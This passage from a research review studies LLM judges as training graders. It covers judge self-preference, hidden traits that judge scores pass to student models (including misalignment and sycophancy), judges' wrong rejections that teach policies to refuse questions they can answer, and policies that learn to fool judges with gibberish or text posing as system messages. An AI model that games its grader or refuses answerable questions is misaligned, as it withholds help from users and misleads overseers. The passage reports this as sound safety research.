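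Answer keys provide a firmer standard than other judges' opinions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark models' answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong without seeing the key. They measured the similarity of two models from their choices on multiple-choice versions of the questions, using

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

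where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%.

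The cause could be shared mistakes rather than style. A judge without the answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Replacing the judge with a model from another company doesn't solve this if that model makes the same mistakes.

The closest thing to a replication of the SFT result found no clear preference leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to write feedback for dental hygiene students. They trained Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on sets of 1,000 to 3,800 examples, then had five judges score the results. They reasoned that if Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's text, the gap between its scores and those of GPT-6.1 Sol should widen as the training set grew. On correctness, the gap widened by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1 for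 the Qwen model but narrowed by 0.053 for the Granite model. None of the seven metrics changed as predicted for both models.

This is weak evidence against preference leakage. Claude wrote the text in every training set, so even the smallest set may have been enough to teach the models Claude's style. The study had no models trained on another generator's text for comparison, and the researchers trained each version only once.

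### Judges trained on another judge's verdicts

Developers sometimes train a small judge to imitate the verdicts of an expensive one, and the small judge can then pick up its teacher's preferences. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations, and another on those of GPT-3.5 for the same pairs of answers. They tested both on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, and on pairs in which GPT-4 had deliberately written a flawed answer and another model had written a better one:

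| Mistral 7B as judge | Accuracy on MT-Bench | Accuracy when GPT-4's answer was worse |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| Trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Trained on corrected GPT-4 verdicts | 71.5% | 39.1% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts made the small judge better on ordinary pairs but much worse at rejecting GPT-4's bad answers. Part of the decline may reflect a bias towards polished text by any author, which the test could not rule out because it had no equally polished bad answers from other models. Training on GPT-3.5's verdicts also made the judge worse at rejecting GPT-4's bad answers, though by less.

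To separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the explanations, Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner. The judge trained on GPT-4's explanations still did worse on the flawed answers, at 18.0% against 23.0% for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's. The gap was smaller than before, so they conclude that both verdicts and explanations pass on the bias. But in their second training dataset the gap grew slightly, from 6.1 to 7.3 points, so the evidence that explanations pass on the bias is stronger than the evidence that verdicts do.

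The correction in the last row used a second model to filter out doubtful verdicts and to rewrite the explanations around serious flaws in the answers. Filtering alone raised accuracy on the flawed answers from 18.2% to 27.4%, and rewriting alone raised it to 33.5%. Liu and colleagues did not train policies with these judges, so it is unknown how much of GPT-4's preference the judges would pass on to a policy never trained directly on GPT-4's text or verdicts.

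A judge can also inherit preferences from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma systematically favoured different values, and traced the differences to the base models' probabilities. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained new reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A developer who wants a judge unrelated to the policy therefore has to check the judge's base model as well as the source of its training labels.

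## Can a judge's scores pass on a preference that the scored text does not show?

The biases described so far concern features that a reader could find in an answer, such as its length or style. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a judge can also pass on a preference unrelated to the text it scores. The researchers gave a judge a preference for an animal and had it score lists of numbers or invented words that a student model had written. In some settings, training on these scores gave the student the same preference, though the effects were often small. Because the researchers planted the preferences, the experiments do not show how often real judges pass on hidden ones.

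### The original effect

Both experiments build on *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), which used text rather than scores. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on these numbers, a copy of the same model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Like preference leakage, this effect starts with a student imitating a teacher's text, but the numbers contain no visible trace of owls. When they put the numbers in the model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preference did not change.

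The effect generally appeared only when the student and teacher started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the two models start out identical and the teacher takes one small training step of any kind. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any text, its parameters move in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases at right angles to it. A judge's scores give the student no output to imitate, so the theorem doesn't establish whether scores alone can have this effect.

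### Pairs chosen by a biased judge

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write the numbers and gave the animal preference to the judge. The student and the judge were separate copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student wrote five continuations of each number sequence, and the researchers scored each one by

log p(text | biased judge) − log p(text | neutral judge).

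The biased judge's prompt told it, for example, to love cats. The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The researchers trained one student on the preferred answers with SFT and another on the pairs with DPO. They also trained students with the labels swapped, which should reverse the effect. Control students learned from continuations chosen by the neutral judge's probabilities alone.

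To measure the students' preferences, the researchers asked them to choose a favourite from five animals and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows how far the preference for the judge's animal moved relative to the control student:

| Judge's favourite | SFT | SFT, labels swapped | DPO | DPO, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 | −0.32 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.98 | −0.28 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
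| Panda | +1.04 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

All twelve shifts have the predicted sign. Students that imitated numbers written by a biased teacher moved by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas, so labels can have as strong an effect as text. But the reported margins of error cover only the 50 test questions, not how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the students.

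In a second round, the trained students wrote new continuations for the judge to score. The gap between normal and swapped labels grew for all three animals with SFT (from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions) but shrank for all three with DPO (from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions). A hidden preference therefore doesn't always build up over repeated training.

This method makes it much easier to pass on a preference than ordinary judging does. Subtracting the neutral judge's score removes everything the two versions of the judge agree on. The judge also picks two of the five continuations, one as the preferred answer and one as the rejected answer. There are 20 ways to do this, which is about 4.3 bits of information, although Magistrali and colleagues describe the signal as a single bit.

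They also tried a more ordinary judge, which saw two continuations and picked the one that better matched its preferences. If the labels carried no signal, the student trained on normal labels should favour the judge's animal more than the student trained on swapped labels does on about half the questions. With a judge biased only by its prompt, it did so on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the effect ran in the wrong direction. A judge that got its preference from training did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. The positive results therefore depend on access to the judge's probabilities for the whole text.

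### One judge's score as the reward

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used no neutral judge and trained the students with GRPO, which rewards each of a student's texts relative to others in its group. The students were a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each student's judge was the same model with an animal preference added by a prompt or by fine-tuning. Students wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, under rules that excluded the animals' names. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. This still differs from ordinary judging, in which the judge is asked how good an answer is.

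Most of what the students learned had nothing to do with animals. To isolate the effect of the preference, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs with the same starting parameters and prompts. One student's judge preferred elephants, for example, and the other's preferred tigers. Let B be the average log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" when a student answers questions about its preferences. The measure of transfer is

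S = ½ [change in B under the elephant judge − change in B under the tiger judge].

Anything that both judges teach equally cancels out.

The researchers tested 48 settings, combining two student models, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because fewer than half of the untrained student's texts followed the rules. In each of the others, they trained between 8 and 28 pairs of students. Transfer was statistically reliable in 17 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. An eighteenth setting narrowly missed that threshold. All 18 shifts were in the judge's direction, and six came from settings that used only numbers. The experiment may have been too small to detect transfer in the remaining 28 settings, so it can't be ruled out there.

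In one of the 18 settings, the text did show the preference. Early in training, between 13% and 18% of one Qwen student's lists contained words that suggest a slug, such as "squishy" and "goo", and these words were more common under the judge that preferred slugs. The results from the other 17 settings remain reliable.

A further test shows that the difference between the judges caused the transfer. In two settings, the researchers scored every text with both judges and rewarded the students with the average. This removed only the part of the reward on which the judges disagreed, which made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, although the students changed about as much overall as before.

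### How numbers can carry a preference

Each training step makes some texts more probable, and this also slightly changes the student's other answers, because the same parameters produce all of them. For a text c, let d(c) be half the difference between the standardised scores from the elephant judge and the tiger judge. Let k(c) be how much B rises when a training step makes c more probable. For one small step on N texts with learning rate η,

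change in S ≈ η · N · cov(d, k).

Suppose the elephant judge favours large numbers more than the tiger judge does. If learning to write large numbers happens to make the student more likely to say "elephant", the covariance is positive and the preference passes to the student. If it makes "elephant" less likely, the student moves towards tigers instead. When a judge is biased towards long answers, researchers can expect the policy to drift towards longer answers, but with a hidden preference the direction also depends on the student.

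Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, which they call emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission, meaning that the judge's scores depend on its animal, was measurable in 45 of the 46 settings. Judges scoring invented words favoured those that shared letters with the animal's name. When judges scored numbers, each animal changed how much they favoured large ones, in a way unrelated to the animal's real size. Much of this came from simply mentioning the animal. Changing the prompt from "You love" to "You hate" left most of the number preferences in place. In three of six settings, judges with the "hate" prompt still moved students towards the animal named in it, so it is partly misleading to say that the student learns what the judge likes.

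Absorption requires that the texts on which the two judges disagree also affect the student's preference, which the covariance in the formula measures. Across 35 settings, the correlation between d and k before training, averaged over several versions of each judge, predicted the final transfer moderately well (r = 0.49). But the setting with the highest correlation showed no reliable transfer.

In the transfer stage, these small effects accumulate over 80 training steps. The student's texts change during training, and so does the effect of each text on the student's preference. In some settings the covariance was near zero at first and grew, while in others it changed sign. Measurements taken before training were therefore a poor guide to which settings would show reliable transfer. A classifier based on them was right 57% of the time, while always predicting no reliable transfer would have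 been right 61% of the time.

The last stage, behaviour, is a change in the answers the student gives. The average S in the 18 settings was 0.035, so the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired students. If one student gave both animals equal probability, the other would favour one by about 51.7% to 48.3%. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings and found a change in two, but both changes were smaller than one percentage point and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Sometimes the shift affected the wrong form of the word. In one setting, the student's preference between "sloth" and "lemur" moved, but not for the capitalised singular that usually begins a direct answer.

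The judge had a much more visible effect on how the students wrote. Its scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the student's own probabilities, so training strengthened the student's existing habits, as the earlier calculation predicts for a policy that judges itself. The reward also favoured short texts because it was summed over tokens. In one setting, the lists shrank to about 30 characters, compared with 79 when the researchers averaged the reward over tokens. The animal preference still passed to the student with the averaged reward, so the transfer did not depend on length.

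### Why a shared base model matters

Kim and Choi then had the Qwen model judge the Llama student and the Llama model judge the Qwen student. The judge's preferred animal still affected the scores in 45 of 46 settings, but the resulting score differences had almost no correlation with those from the student's own model. Training on these scores no longer moved the student consistently towards the judge's preference.

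No transfer was detected in any of the 46 settings, or in 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters. Eight of those 16 tests used a judge from the student's own model family, so sharing a family is not enough for a preference to transfer.

These tests used only eight pairs of students per setting, while every reliable result in the main experiment had at least 16, so the averages are a fairer comparison. Across the 46 settings, the average S was 0.016 when the student and judge shared a base model and 0.002 (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005) when they came from different families. Judges from another family seem to pass on much less, but a small effect remains possible.

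A preference can sometimes pass between models that do not share a base model. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied a selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) to 740,000 pairs of ordinary answers. They measured how much an instruction to flatter and always agree with the user increased a small OLMo model's preference for the chosen answer in each pair, and kept 25,000 of the pairs with the largest increases. DPO on these pairs made the OLMo model and four unrelated models more sycophantic than DPO on randomly selected pairs did. A prompt describing a malicious AI had a similar effect.

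Different models probably share more associations in ordinary language than in lists of numbers, and keeping only about 3% of the pairs makes the signal much stronger. A developer who uses a judge to filter a large dataset therefore can't assume that the judge is safe because it is unrelated to the policy. But it may be possible to detect the problem before training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for a system prompt that would make an untrained model's preferences fit the selected data. For almost all the models, at least one of three searches found a prompt that revealed the hidden trait, while searches on random data almost never did.

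### Undesirable dispositions

Scores can also pass on traits more worrying than a preference for elephants. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment just by scoring each token the student wrote. Scoring each token gives the student far more information than one score for a whole text.

To test single scores, Kim and Choi replaced the animals with rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, each paired with a milder opposite. The students still wrote only numbers or invented words. At the end of training, transfer was reliable in six of 12 settings, but in two of them it went against the judge's preference. In one of those two, students leaned more towards politeness when their judge favoured rudeness than when it favoured politeness. Some Qwen students became more likely to describe themselves as rude or harsh. The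 estimated effect on their choices was at most one percentage point, and the researchers calculated it from probabilities rather than from the students' written answers.

Kim and Choi suggest testing a judge for a list of such traits before training, by measuring how its scores align with the student's preferences. In their 12 settings, the three with the weakest alignment showed no transfer. In the other nine, the student at first moved in the predicted direction, but in two of them it later reversed, so the test predicted the start of training better than the end.

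## Which of a judge's errors carry over to new questions?

A judge may wrongly accept or reject one particular answer, or it may repeatedly misjudge a kind of question or a form of answer. Any of these errors can affect the policy on its training questions, but developers mostly care about how it handles new ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared these errors in 814 training runs. The policies mostly memorised mistakes about single answers, but generalised from mistakes about kinds of question and forms of answer.

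### The experiment

Two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run trained one policy with GRPO on 750 questions from one of three public collections (TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-open) and tested it on about 750 others. A KL-divergence penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

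The main graders were judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that graded without an answer key. Each estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold the researchers set. Some comparison runs used the answer key instead. Others used the key but also rejected some right answers at random, which made the policy abstain about as often as it would under a strict judge.

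At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted between 18% and 55% of the wrong answers to PopQA questions, and policies trained with the Qwen3.5-9B judge learned to answer almost everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They also tried a milder setting, at which the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

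A judge that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On PopQA, 83% of the untrained Llama model's answers were right, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting accepted 37% of all answers. It therefore had to reject at least about 55% of the right answers, and it rejected 56%. Almost all of these errors came from the threshold rather than from gaps in the judge's knowledge. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right and the threshold was about 98%. The judge could still make mistakes in choosing which right answers to reject.

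### Single answers

On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. The comparison with other judges is important because there are some wrong answers that every judge accepts.

Yue and Vance also built a grader whose mistakes followed no pattern that a policy could learn. It used a hash, a function that turns text into an effectively random number, to choose 35% of all wrong answers, and it always accepted those. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the wrong answers its policies gave to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of the wrong answers they gave to new questions, which is about the rate expected by chance.

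The policies learned these mistakes by training on the same questions repeatedly. The researchers varied how often each question appeared while keeping the number of training steps the same. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 points when a question appeared a second time and by 24 to 28 points by its fifth appearance. Adding training steps without more repetition made almost no difference.

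Similarly, in Zhang's experiment with faulty program tests, errors that never averaged out on their own tasks had little effect on performance on new tasks. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the policy trained with them finished only 0.20 points behind the one trained with stricter tests.

Policies trained with lenient judges also gave more wrong answers to new questions, because they never learned to abstain. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions when trained with the Qwen judge at its usual threshold, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key.

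A grader's correct verdicts on single answers were not much more useful on new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule that sampled 32 answers from the untrained model and abstained on the questions where the samples agreed least. The rule abstained as often as the trained policy. On a reward scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above. Neither gain was clearly different from zero. When they followed individual questions, Yue and Vance found the grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in 100.

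Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, reached a similar conclusion about another training method. The untrained models had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained policies declined. Withholding the untrained models' least certain answers worked equally well, since 84.6% of those were wrong. But training also produced a net gain of about five correct answers per 100 questions answered, more than Yue and Vance found. The KL penalty in Yue and Vance's experiment may have limited such gains.

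A grader's knowledge can help more if the grader is still available for new questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to screen Qwen3-14B's answers. On TriviaQA, the system answered 31% of questions with an error rate of 14.5%. When it relied on the original model's own confidence instead, it answered 20% with an error rate of 23.0%. Reinforcement learning on the answering model brought no consistent gain. Even with the screen, the system scored worse on NQ-open than one that always abstained.

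### Kinds of question

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. The untrained Llama model answered 12 of them correctly, and the Qwen judge at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those answers.

To see what the policy had learned from this, Yue and Vance asked it for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones. All six trained copies still answered "Astana" for Kazakhstan but declined to name the capital of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia or South Vietnam, although all 32 of the untrained model's samples had been right.

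When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" in the policy's output, it could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. Training had mainly changed which questions the policy would answer.

Some of the loss comes from strictness alone. The table shows the results for Llama with the Qwen judge. The last column gives the loss under random rejections in runs that abstained about as often:

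| Judge's threshold | Right training answers rejected | "I don't know" on new questions | Known former capitals refused | Refused after random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (usual) | 13% | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.80 (accepts as many answers as the key) | 26% | 26% | 42% | 5% |
| 0.94 (accepts about 50%) | 42% | 48% | 88% | 33% |
| 0.98 (accepts about 35%) | 56% | 61% | 98% | 54% |

At the strictest setting, Llama refused more than half of these capitals even when the rejections were random. The comparison is clearer at a threshold of 0.80, where Llama refused 42% with the judge and 5% with random rejections, although the five runs with the judge ranged from 10% to 68%. The refusal rate for former capitals at this threshold also depended on which judge was used in training. It was 38% with Mistral, 7% with OLMo and 3% with Gemma.

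The best evidence comes from a planted-bias experiment that did not run a judge. Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the 0.80 threshold onto the training questions, then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. Llama refused questions about 5% of the former capitals it knew when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them. Across three runs of each kind, the refusal rates ranged from 0% to 13% and from 79% to 100%, respectively. Because everything else about the grader stayed the same, the 12 verdicts must have caused the difference.

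They also varied the number of rejections, this time using a copy of the Mistral judge's verdicts at its strictest setting. Each figure is the average of two runs:

| Rejected, out of the 12 right answers | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in the category. The grader's verdicts on similar questions also mattered. Some graders rejected whole types of question but accepted every right answer about a capital. The policies trained on their verdicts abstained on about two thirds of new questions but refused at most 2% of the former capitals. Another grader's rejections were picked by a hash and happened to include many answers about both former and present-day states. Llama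 then refused 95% of the former capitals and 60% of the present-day ones.

### Why the policy can go further than its judge

A policy can turn a judge's partial preference between two kinds of question into a rule. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about the unseen former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Across the four judges tested on capitals, Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the questions about former capitals on which its own judge would have accepted the right answer.

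A policy can also refuse questions less often than its judge rejects right answers to them. At the milder setting, the OLMo judge rejected 44% of the right answers about former states, but Llama refused only 7% of the questions. A policy tends to stop answering a kind of question when the judge rejects most answers to it, and to keep answering when the judge rejects a minority. This is plausible because "I don't know" earns more reward on average only when an answer's chance of acceptance is below one half. But the pattern was weaker for the Qwen policy, which usually refused a smaller share of questions about former capitals than the share of answers its judge rejected.

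*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) suggests how so few examples could have a broad effect. In its analysis of models that reward themselves by majority vote, a parameter that moves all answers in the same direction gets a training signal from every problem, while a parameter that matters for only one problem gets a signal only from that one. The signals from rejecting Rome, Belgrade and Saigon could similarly add up in whatever parameters represent former states. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on Yue and Vance's policies.

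The same effect appeared on questions about countries. The judges had often rejected right answers to "In what country is X?", so Yue and Vance tested the trained policies on 2,569 fresh PopQA questions. Of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly and almost unanimously before training, it refused 83% after training with strict judges, 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. For Qwen the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. These percentages are based on only 85 questions for Llama and 70 for Qwen, and at the milder setting Llama refused no more of them than it did after random rejections.

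The effect of wrong rejections depends on whether the policy can avoid them by changing its answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* describes an arithmetic grader that rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, so the fault only delayed its progress. But a policy cannot change the subject of a question. If the grader always rejects its answers about former states such as Yugoslavia, only "I don't know" earns any reward. In a task with no reward for abstaining, the policy would receive no useful signal on those questions.

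The answer key can cause similar damage, because it accepts only certain wordings. On NQ-open it rejected 37% to 39% of the untrained policies' right answers, and these errors occurred on all kinds of question. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs produced a policy that answered "I don't know" to everything. Those four policies had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

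### Forms of answer

A policy can reproduce a form, such as a long sentence, whatever the question. In the eight runs mentioned earlier, from Yue and Vance's experiment, policies learned to write longer answers to new questions. The grader accepted right answers as usual, but also 80% of the wrong answers with at least five words.

A judge's preference for a form of answer can also help. After training with the OLMo judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, about twice as long as before. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the marking, which was sometimes lenient, but Yue and Vance read 14 of these answers and found most simply corrected a year or place.

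In an extreme case, a small Granite policy trained without the KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, because its judge accepted that sentence.

### When the policy can recognise the trigger

Yue and Vance put the different errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A score of 0 means that nothing carried over, and a score of 1 means that the effect was as large on new questions as on the old ones:

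| Error in the grader | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's own rejections of right answers | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
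| Rejects most right answers to eight types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The results suggest that a bias carries over to new questions when the policy can detect what triggers it, either in the question or in its own answer. A policy can detect that a question is about a former state or that its answer is long, but it cannot compute a hash, and a wrong answer that was rewarded on one question doesn't help it predict which wrong answer will be rewarded on the next. The same rule fits position bias, which the policy should not learn when the order is random.

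Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm a faulty grader does depends less on how often it errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The capitals add a case where the policy does not write the questions, so it cannot produce the trigger, but it can still learn how to respond to it.

The rule predicts which errors carry over better than it predicts how much they carry over. Yue and Vance expected a judge's rejections to have a larger effect on new questions when the rejections were easier to predict from the question. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between predictability and effect was 0.31, with an interval that included zero. The share of right answers that the judge rejects also matters. Rejecting 80% of the right answers to a type of question increased refusals on new questions of that type by 39 points, while rejecting 50% increased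 them by only 10.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses the loss

Accuracy and abstention rates are averages over all questions, and a strict judge mostly changes which questions a policy abstains on rather than how often it abstains. Policies trained with judges at the strictest setting withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions. Policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections withheld 26.6. The totals were almost equal because the judges' policies withheld more known answers on the kinds of question their judge accepted least and fewer on others.

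At the 0.80 threshold, training with the Qwen judge would look like a success. Llama gave only a third as many wrong answers as it did with the usual threshold, and its score for correct answers and appropriate abstentions was almost the same (81.0, compared with 81.7). A developer couldn't tell from these figures that Llama had stopped naming 42% of the former capitals it knew. In the experiment that changed only 12 verdicts, the score under the answer key did fall, from 74.1 to 71.4. A developer might notice such a drop, but couldn't tell from it which questions were responsible.

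Developers can easily find the loss by counting refusals separately for each kind of question. They can also look for it before training by collecting the answers the untrained model gives almost every time and counting how many the judge rejects in each category. For Llama, this count gave a fairly accurate ranking of the kinds of question the policy later refused at the two strictest settings, but not at the milder one. The count can also miss a problem within a category. For example, the judges accepted most answers about capitals because most of those questions concerned familiar countries.

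A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. The five-judge jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but at the strictest setting it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers about former states. Llama then refused 95% of the former capitals it knew, and Qwen refused 85%. A more lenient jury would have rejected two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train policies with it.

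In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of their ten judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, so the judges' votes provided only about as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges. Adding judges reduces the effect of errors that only one judge makes, but not of errors that most of them share.

### Using the policy's own vote

If a grader's knowledge of individual answers hardly carries over to new questions, a policy might learn when to abstain without an outside grader. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers from the untrained model for each training question. They treated the majority answer as correct if at least 20 of the 32 agreed. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

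Across six combinations of policy and question collection, this method scored on average 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Llama refused 11% of the questions about former capitals that it could answer, and Qwen refused 9%. Training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than the vote, and neither policy lost any capital questions it could answer, but this required a much larger model.

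The method works only if agreement is a good sign of correctness. Qwen was overconfident on TriviaQA, where its most common answer reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. When only 20 samples had to agree, the policy answered too often and scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Raising the requirement to 27 fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to choose the number. A requirement that is too strict brings back the other problem. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama refused 59% of the former capitals.

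Other studies have had much worse results with majority votes. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which the accuracy of the policy's sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward kept rising. Yue and Vance took the vote once, before training, so training could not change the answers used to grade the policy. They also trained for only 120 steps and used a KL penalty.

### Other models and tasks

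The KL penalty also helps keep a judge's mistakes about single answers from spreading to new questions. With it, between 8% and 17% of the policies' answers to new questions changed during training, compared with 22% to 94% without it. In two runs without the penalty, a lenient judge roughly halved Llama's accuracy on new questions when the researchers forced the model to answer. A developer who trains without such a penalty therefore can't assume that these mistakes will affect only the training questions.

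Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements in 446 runs with three smaller policies. Two of the policies showed the same pattern, but the judges' rejections had a weaker effect on new questions. The third, the Granite policy that repeated its judge's favoured sentence, did not show the pattern.

All of these experiments used short factual answers and small models, and both of the lost categories came from PopQA. The researchers also tried a task in which a model had to decide whether to comply with harmless and harmful requests. Two untrained models responded to 1,700 requests, and two judges scored the replies. The judges' wrong rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, which left no pattern for a policy to learn, and the researchers did not train policies on the task. It is still unknown whether a judge that wrongly rejects answers to harmless questions about chemistry,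 for example, would teach a policy to refuse those questions.

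## Can one predict which flaw a policy will exploit first?

Some of a judge's flaws never affect training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with small language models judging its answers against the answer key. They fine-tuned one of these judges to make it more accurate. The policy learned to fool the fine-tuned judge but not the original, although the original had accepted many nonsensical answers in direct tests.

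A list of the judge's flaws is not enough to predict which one a policy will exploit first, because GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it. In one run of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word, but the policy never used that word, and training went much as it did with a correct grader.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first flaw a policy will exploit from a number they call exposure:

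exposure = N · p · FPR.

N is the number of answers the policy generates per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards per step for answers with that pattern at the start of training.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of them, and that the judge accepts 60% of the time, earns about 1.5 rewards per step. A second pattern that appears in 0.5% of them, and that the judge accepts 90% of the time, earns about 1.2. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate. Each reward makes a pattern slightly more common, which leads to more rewards. If every pattern needs roughly the same number of rewards to become widespread, the one that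 earns rewards fastest will become widespread first.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues had to vary the starting rate and the false-positive rate independently. They used 14 patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. None contains a real attempt at the problem. The patterns include lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, text posing as a system message, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. They tested seven judges on 471 problems and measured how often each judge accepted an example of each pattern as the correct answer.

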